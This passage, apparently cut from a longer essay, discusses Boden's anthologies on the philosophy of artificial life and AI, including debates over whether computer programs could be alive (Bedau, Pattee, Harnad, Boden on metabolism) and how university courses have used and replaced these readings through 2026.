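Clark and Hendriks-Jansen focus more on explaining the behaviour that does emerge from interaction. Clark argues that as the interactions between parts become more complex, the explanation depends less on the parts and more on their organization. He describes that organization using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how quantities change together over time. But as his title suggests, he wants the levels of explanation to interlock. Hendriks-Jansen holds that scientists can explain a creature's behaviour by the patterns that emerge between it and its surroundings, without first building a working model of its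 mind. In a related paper, which Libarynth summarises, he draws on a navigating robot built by Maja Mataric and proposes that psychology use such patterns as its basic kinds. Neither approach resolves Kirsh's difficulty with behaviour that concerns absent things.

Four other chapters approach A-Life from biology or the philosophy of mind. Wheeler draws on Heidegger to question the idea that animals represent a ready-made world. McFarland argues that evolution has fitted animals' behaviour to the costs they face, and that engineers could design robots on the same principle. Maynard Smith reminds A-Life researchers how much they can still learn from real organisms and natural selection. Burian and Richardson sympathetically critique Kauffman's work on how order arises in evolution.

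### Could anything in a computer be alive?

In *The Nature of Life*, Bedau (1996) looks for one property that explains why the usual signs of life occur together. Listing the signs doesn't explain this. Metabolism is a better candidate, but a candle flame also takes in material and energy, and few people would call it alive. Bedau proposes "supple adaptation", an unending capacity to produce new solutions to unforeseen problems. A thermostat lacks this capacity because it adapts to changes in temperature only by switching on or off.

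Natural selection does not guarantee supple adaptation. If the standard of success is fixed, as when engineers evolve a circuit for one purpose, the population eventually stops adapting. But when organisms are part of one another's surroundings, one organism's adaptation changes the problems the others face, so adaptation can continue.

Bedau's proposal implies that the whole evolving system is alive in the primary sense, and that a single organism is alive because of its connection with that system. Mules therefore count as living, although they are usually infertile, because they owe their existence to fertile animals. A changing economy might also count as alive. Bedau accepts this because he is trying to find what explains living things, not to capture the everyday meaning of the word. Boden objects that, if evolution were part of the definition, a population that had stopped evolving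 would not count as living, and creationism would be self-contradictory instead of merely false. Bedau replies that species which never evolve are fantasies, and that we can learn nothing about actual life from them.

Researchers can test his account. They can measure how much each genotype has been exposed to natural selection by adding up its share of the population over time. A genotype that makes up 20, 30 and 10 per cent of the population at three successive counts has a total of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If new genotypes keep reaching higher totals than chance would produce, the system is still adapting.

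Bedau applied this method to Tierra and found that the ancestor died out at about time 500, as a shorter and faster program replaced it. A new pattern began at about 3,500, when parasites became common. From about 15,000, one genotype dominated the rest of the run. Tierra certainly adapted, but this run is weak evidence that it would have kept adapting.

In *Learning from functionalism*, Elliott Sober uses functionalism to assess strong A-Life. He distinguishes using a computer to study a model of life, which population geneticists had adopted in the 1960s and which he considers uncontroversial, from regarding the computer as alive, which he rejects. Engineers can calculate the stress on a bridge with a computer, but the computer is not a bridge. Functionalism gives Langton some support, since it allows that life could exist in many materials. But bridges can also be made of many materials,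 and a program that describes a bridge still can't do what a bridge does, such as carry traffic.

Howard Pattee distinguishes a simulation, which represents something in symbols, from a realization, which performs its functions. According to Libarynth, Pattee argues that living systems are those that make measurements. A bacterium does something like this when a chemical binds to its surface and changes how it swims, turning a physical condition into a signal it can use. In Tierra, by contrast, everything a program encounters is already code. On Pattee's view, an artificial organism could be a realization of life, but it would need to deal with a physical world.

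Stevan Harnad makes a similar point with a fantasy in Times Higher Education. Suppose that Boeing 747s grew on trees and nobody knew how they flew. One group of researchers tries to build a plane, while another simulates one. The simulators succeed first and show the public a plane soaring across a screen, but a child shouts that it is only a cartoon. The simulators may have discovered the principles of flight, and could prove it by using them to build a real plane, but they have not yet made anything fly. Harnad thinks people are more easily misled about life than about flight because they can observe living things but not the property of being alive. The argument resembles Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.

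But some simulations produce the real thing. Bedau (1992), in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, had already noted that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, whereas a computer's jazz improvisations seem to be real jazz and its proofs are real proofs. Harnad therefore assumes that life is more like flight than like jazz. To show this, he would need to identify some property of life that a simulation cannot have.

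### Boden's answer: metabolism

Boden later argued that metabolism is such a property. She distinguishes three senses of the word. Her examples include Grey Walter's two mechanical "tortoises", built around 1950, which moved around the floor and recharged their own batteries. Another is the computer game *Creatures*, whose animals, called norns, have simulated genes, brains and body chemistry, and were mourned by some players when they died.

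| What metabolism requires | Norn | Tortoise | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depending on energy to exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having one's own supply of energy to spend on activities | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Using energy and matter to build and maintain one's own body | No | No | Yes |

Langton and Ray could appeal to the first sense, since virtual creatures vanish if someone unplugs the computer. Boden thinks biologists mean the third. A living body tends to fall apart, so it has to keep making its own materials, storing energy and releasing it when needed. She concludes that strong A-Life is impossible. Her criterion also excludes the robots of the time, which used real energy but did not build or maintain themselves.

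Boden sees no reason to drop metabolism from the definition of life unless one already believes that life is purely abstract. This puts the burden of proof on her opponents, but it does not quite prove her case. Norns lack metabolism, an important feature of every known organism, but her opponents can still ask why every possible organism must have it.

Her position is compatible with her reply to Searle, in which she argued that brain tissue may matter only for what it does. She does not require any particular material for life either, and allows that a living artefact might have an exotic chemistry, perhaps even one without carbon. The material still matters because of what it does, but for life it has to do physical work.

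### Biology or the philosophy of AI?

Brian Keeley thought philosophers relied too much on AI when they discussed A-Life. Harnad had argued in 1994 that the field faced its own version of the Chinese room problem, and a paper Keeley published that year was partly a response, as Libarynth notes. In his 1998 review of Boden's book, Keeley argued that the most interesting questions about A-Life come from biology, and that philosophers should pay more attention to how it differs from AI. The dispute over metabolism supports him, since it has no obvious counterpart in the older debate about whether computers think. Ruse's review (1999), *Margaret A. Boden, ed., The Philosophy of Artificial Life*, also looked outside AI for comparisons. Its three references are to books by Haldane, Kauffman and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, none of them about AI.

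Other readers objected to the historical chapters. Harnad found Aristotle's views interesting but could not see their relevance, and thought even less of the material on Spencer and Dewey. Another reviewer, in 1997, wanted only the best current ideas and did not care how close famous past thinkers had come to current thinking.

The chapter on Aristotle is easier to defend than these complaints suggest. Aristotle recognised life by a family of powers, including nutrition, perception, movement and thought, and a plant can be alive with only some of them. Gareth Matthews asks what unites these powers, which is very close to Bedau's question about the modern lists. Nutrition, the one power Aristotle thought all mortal living things share, is also close to metabolism in Boden's strictest sense.

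Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter bears on the relation between life and mind. Spencer described life as the continuous adjustment of an organism's internal conditions to external ones, and saw intelligence as a more elaborate form of the same process. Dewey put more weight on how organisms change their surroundings. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith later explained that AI had unsettled the idea that life and mind are continuous, because it seemed to show that some aspects of cognition could occur in nonliving things.

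That question matters for Boden's suggestion that AI might be a sub-class of A-Life, which assumes that minds must grow out of living systems. She rejects the view that everything alive has knowledge, but everything with a mind might still have to be alive. If so, and if life requires metabolism in her strictest sense, no program could have a mind, even if it passed Turing's test.

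## How the books were reviewed and used in teaching

The publisher describes the 1990 volume as "a clearly signposted pathway" into the disputes over AI, and quotes reviews from two journals that considered it as a course book. The reviewer in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* thought it "would make an acceptable textbook" for advanced undergraduates or postgraduates. The *Minds and Machines* reviewer was warmer, saying it would be welcome in any graduate or upper-level undergraduate course on the theoretical foundations of AI. Both had fairly experienced students in mind, which seems right for a book that ends with Cussins's seventy pages on concepts. Publishers choose quotations that help sell a book, so these extracts are poor evidence of what the reviewers disliked.

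Most of the guidance for readers is in Boden's introduction. The reviewer in *AI Magazine* found three kinds of objection to Turing there, but they are only a loose guide to the papers.

Brian Keeley, an early admirer of the 1996 volume, predicted in a note in Libarynth's bibliography that it would be the "standard text" for some time, since it contains many of the best papers on the list as well as new ones. The note is initialed "bk", and Keeley compiled the original list. He had no chapter in the book. In his 1998 review, he recommended it together with *Artificial Life: An Overview*, Langton's collection of the first three issues of the field's journal.

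Other reviewers praised Boden's editing but had reservations about some of the chapters. Harnad, in Times Higher Education, admired how she had integrated her contributors' diverse views, but learned less from the philosophers' chapters than from the others. Another reviewer, in 1997, called the book a mixed bag, with an uneven level of treatment and some ground covered several times, but thought the introduction excellent. The paperback cost $19.95, according to Ruse's review, so a teacher could reasonably ask students to buy it.

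### Courses that used the anthologies

Mark Bedau asked students to buy the 1996 anthology for a philosophy course at Reed College in Oregon. *Constructive approaches to the emergence and evolution of life* (Bedau 2003) listed it first among seven required books and assigned ten of its fifteen chapters. Students began with Langton's manifesto. They read Ray's paper in the part of the course on self-replicating programs, whose software included versions of Tierra and a similar system, Avida.

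In the second half, Bedau's students read Boden, Clark and Hendriks-Jansen on emergence, and then all five papers in Parts IV and V, on the concept of life and strong A-Life. The chapters on Aristotle, Spencer and Dewey, which some reviewers thought unnecessary, were therefore required reading. Bedau left out the chapters by Wheeler, Kirsh, Maynard Smith, McFarland, and Burian and Richardson. But he assigned a whole book by Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry and another by Kauffman, so his students read Kauffman's own account as well as other people's views of such work. Bedau had written one of the anthology's chapters, so his choice of it is not independent evidence of its appeal.

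The 1990 volume was one of four assigned books in a course at Earlham College in Indiana. Suber (2001), in *Philosophy of Minds & Machines*, assigned the six chapters by Turing, Newell and Simon, Dennett, Searle, Boden, and the Dreyfus brothers. These fill 142 pages, about a third of the book. He assigned only the Dreyfuses' chapter, the least technical, from the last five papers, which cover connectionism and the brain. He used the anthology as a source of well-known arguments and a textbook by Jack Copeland for much of the background.

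Other courses include the books on longer reading lists, which makes it harder to know whether students read them. Lingnan University's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a syllabus for a third-year elective in Hong Kong, lists both anthologies as supplementary reading, while the required reading is selections from three other books. The syllabus is undated, but one of its web links was checked in November 2008.

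Northeastern University London's *NCHAI750 Minds and Machines Course Descriptor* (2022) lists the 1990 volume as "indicative reading". The university uses this list when it approves or modifies a course, and students get a separate, current list each year. The university's *LPHIL7254 Minds and Machines Course Descriptor* (July 2024), for a master's programme, still lists the volume. That descriptor also lists Turing's and Searle's papers separately, from the journals that first published them, although both are in Boden's book.

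These syllabuses show that teachers used both anthologies, but not how widely, because teachers who put a syllabus online and leave it there for twenty years are not a random sample.

### Teaching Searle and Boden together

Boden placed her reply to Searle directly after his paper, and teachers followed the same order. At Earlham, Suber's class discussed Searle on Friday 2 March 2001 and Boden the following Friday, with a chapter of Copeland's textbook in between. On both days, two students presented the text for about fifteen minutes and then led the discussion for half an hour. After one more class on the Chinese room, everyone handed in a paper of three to five pages. Suber told them the purpose was "not merely to understand Turing and Searle, but to decide whether they are right". Boden's chapter suits this assignment because it shows students an argument against Searle before they write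 their own papers.

A teacher at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi left fuller notes on such a class. One session introduced Searle's challenge, and the next, *Robot Intentionality II*, covered Boden's reply, another by the philosopher Ned Block, and a later paper by Searle. The teacher began the second session by reviewing the puzzling notion of intentionality, quoting a passage that uses Santa Claus as an example. A sentence about Santa is about him only because people use it that way, but a person's own thought about Santa does not seem to borrow its meaning from anyone else. The question for AI is whether a program's symbols could ever have meaning of their own, as the thought seems to.

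The notes then distinguish the two replies. Boden argues that following rules for symbols can produce some intentionality, however slight. Block argues that understanding differs from knowing that one understands, so the man in the room might, without knowing it, be running a system that understands Chinese. The teacher was unsure whether students should accept Boden's minimal intentionality, but thought it much harder to dismiss her demand that Searle explain why brain tissue should matter rather than what the tissue does.

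The class ran out of time for Searle's later paper and postponed it to the next meeting. The paper was a sensible addition because the anthology gives Boden the last word. The course would then turn to Fred Dretske, who accepts the thought experiment and asks what a machine would need besides computation for its symbols to mean something.

### The comparison with *Mind Design*

K. A. Markham of Cardiff, one of the university teachers whom the publisher quotes, welcomed the 1990 volume as an addition to earlier collections. The best known of these was probably John Haugeland's *Mind Design*, which has had three editions. The table shows which of the fifteen papers in Boden's volume also appear in *Mind Design*.

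| Paper in the 1990 volume | *Mind Design* (1981) | *Mind Design II* (1997) | *Mind Design III* (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Computing Machinery and Intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searle, Minds, Brains, and Programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boden, Escaping from the Chinese Room | No | No | Yes |
| Newell and Simon, Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marr, Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View | Yes | No | No |
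| The other ten papers | No | No | No |

Boden's 1990 anthology shares few papers with Haugeland's *Mind Design* (1981), even though the editors often chose the same people. Both included Dennett, Hubert Dreyfus and McDermott, but with different papers. Haugeland chose McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", while Boden chose a paper from a decade later, in which McDermott gave up on writing down common sense in logic. Haugeland left Turing out of the first edition because he meant it as a sequel to *Minds and Machines*, edited by Alan Ross Anderson in 1964, and took only papers written after that book.

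Haugeland kept four essays for the second edition, *Mind Design II*, and added Turing's paper and eleven more recent ones. Several of the additions fill gaps in Boden's selection. They include a much shortened version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism and a paper by Smolensky defending it. The book also includes Brooks's own case for robots without internal representations, which Boden's 1996 volume presents through Kirsh's criticism.

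Unlike any edition of *Mind Design*, Boden's 1990 anthology includes McCulloch and Pitts's paper, Sloman's on emotions, and three in which Dennett, Hayes and McDermott discuss the frame problem and common sense. A teacher who wanted to spend several weeks on that dispute would do better with Boden. Haugeland's second edition is the better choice for the argument between connectionists and defenders of symbolic AI, since it includes papers from both sides.

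In a 1998 review of Haugeland's *Mind Design II*, Akman judged the book an excellent choice for a course on AI and philosophy, particularly at graduate level, though he found its emphasis on connectionism heavy. He would have dropped Newell and Simon, because every modern AI textbook covered their ideas. Boden endorsed the new edition, welcoming it as an update that kept the old foundations and added connectionism, situated AI and dynamical systems theory as "extra storeys". She left readers to judge whether the foundations needed reworking.

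Carl Craver and Colin Klein produced *Mind Design III*, the third edition, after Haugeland's death. They kept Newell and Simon despite Akman's advice, and added papers on deep neural networks and on causal reasoning in machine learning. According to the publisher, each section also has a new introduction, with suggestions for coursework. Boden's 1990 volume has had no such revision, so its reading list reflects the field as it was in 1990. One bookshop lists the paperback as unavailable, with no date for its return.

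### The later life of Boden's reply

"Escaping from the Chinese Room" has been more successful than the anthology that made it easy to find. John Heil reprinted it in *Philosophy of Mind: A Guide and Anthology* (2004). The University of Sussex's record of Boden's chapter describes what appears to be the same book as a teaching collection of fifty texts with discussion questions. Heil's book covers the philosophy of mind in general, so its readers need no particular interest in AI to come across the chapter.

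Morton (2020) placed it in a unit of *Philosophy of Mind* called "Can Machines Have Minds?", after Turing and Searle and before a defence of rights for AI by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. In 2023, Craver and Klein included it in *Mind Design III*, in a part on intentionality and understanding, where it directly follows Searle's paper, as it did in the 1990 volume.

Alnica Visser goes further in a comment on the Diversity Reading List, a website that suggests texts to philosophy teachers. Visser calls Boden's chapter an excellent summary of the Chinese room argument and says that teachers can set it after Searle's paper or in place of it. Replacing Searle would free up a week, but the approach taken in the courses at Earlham and Corpus Christi is better, because students who read only Boden would know the argument only through an opponent trying to refute it.

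In *Philosophy of AI*, a seminar at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Leefmann (2023) assigned five papers that are all in the 1990 volume, but took them from other books. The papers by Turing, Searle, and Newell and Simon came from *Mind Design II*, Boden's from Heil's anthology, and Dennett's from a collection on the frame problem. Searle's and Boden's papers were assigned for the same session. All five were also among the six that Suber chose at Earlham in 2001, so the selection had hardly changed in twenty-two years, although the books it was drawn from had. Leefmann also added newer material, including a talk by David Chalmers on whether a large language model could be conscious.

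### Reading lists in 2025 and 2026

Students at Sussex, where Boden taught for decades, now first encounter her work through a short survey, *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). Its first chapter, which explains what AI is to students with no technical background, is essential reading for week 1 of *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, along with Turing's 1950 paper, according to the ten-week syllabus that the module's teacher posted online. A review of the book in *Book and Software Reviews* gives its length as only 169 pages and calls it accessible but dense, and not an easy read.

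The Sussex course spends its first three weeks on thought, intelligence and consciousness in machines, roughly the topics of the 1990 volume. The other seven weeks cover whether AI threatens human survival; its effects on democracy, information and the economy; people's relationships with AI systems; and the future. The University of Sussex's official 2025/26 page for *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (V7092)* also lists as topics whether AI systems can think and feel and how people should treat them.

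Other departments have also used the survey, though at least one now gives it lower priority. Stockholm University's literature list for spring 2024 includes the 2018 version, Boden's *Very Short Introduction*. The University of York's *Topics in the Philosophy of AI Syllabus 2024* (2024) recommends the first chapter of the 2016 edition. By 2025–26, Stuart (2026) had moved that chapter down to background reading in *Topics in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists Searle's paper and Dennett's paper on the frame problem as recommended but not essential.

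Two other courses from 2025 give Searle a more prominent place, without pairing him with Boden's reply. At Tübingen, Genin and Wong (2025), in *Topics in the Philosophy of AI*, open with his 1980 paper and go on to Hubert Dreyfus, whom they take from *Mind Design II*. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Allen (2025), in *Philosophy of Computing and AI*, uses no textbook and links to each reading online. Allen teaches Searle's 1990 article in *Scientific American* with the answer that Paul and Patricia Churchland published alongside it, which serves the same purpose as Boden's reply. The pairing also suits a course on neural networks, because Searle's article extends his original Chinese room argument to connectionism by imagining a gymnasium full of people.

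Allen follows Turing's paper with a 2024 study of whether GPT-4 passes the Turing test, and asks students whether the researchers' test was really Turing's. Later weeks cover algorithmic bias and whether AI can do science. York has whole weeks on ethics, on power and labour, on art, and on war and responsibility. An undated module description for Birkbeck's *Minds, Machines, and Meaning* adds interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a trained network) and alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

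The courses at York, Sussex and Santa Barbara have no week on artificial life, but some of its questions are still taught. One of Stuart's two essential readings for the week on the nature of intelligence is a 2016 paper by Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno on the origin of minimal cognition and how to model it synthetically. The recommended papers include one by Bich and William Bechtel about eating and cognition in sponges and *Trichoplax*, animals that have no neurons.
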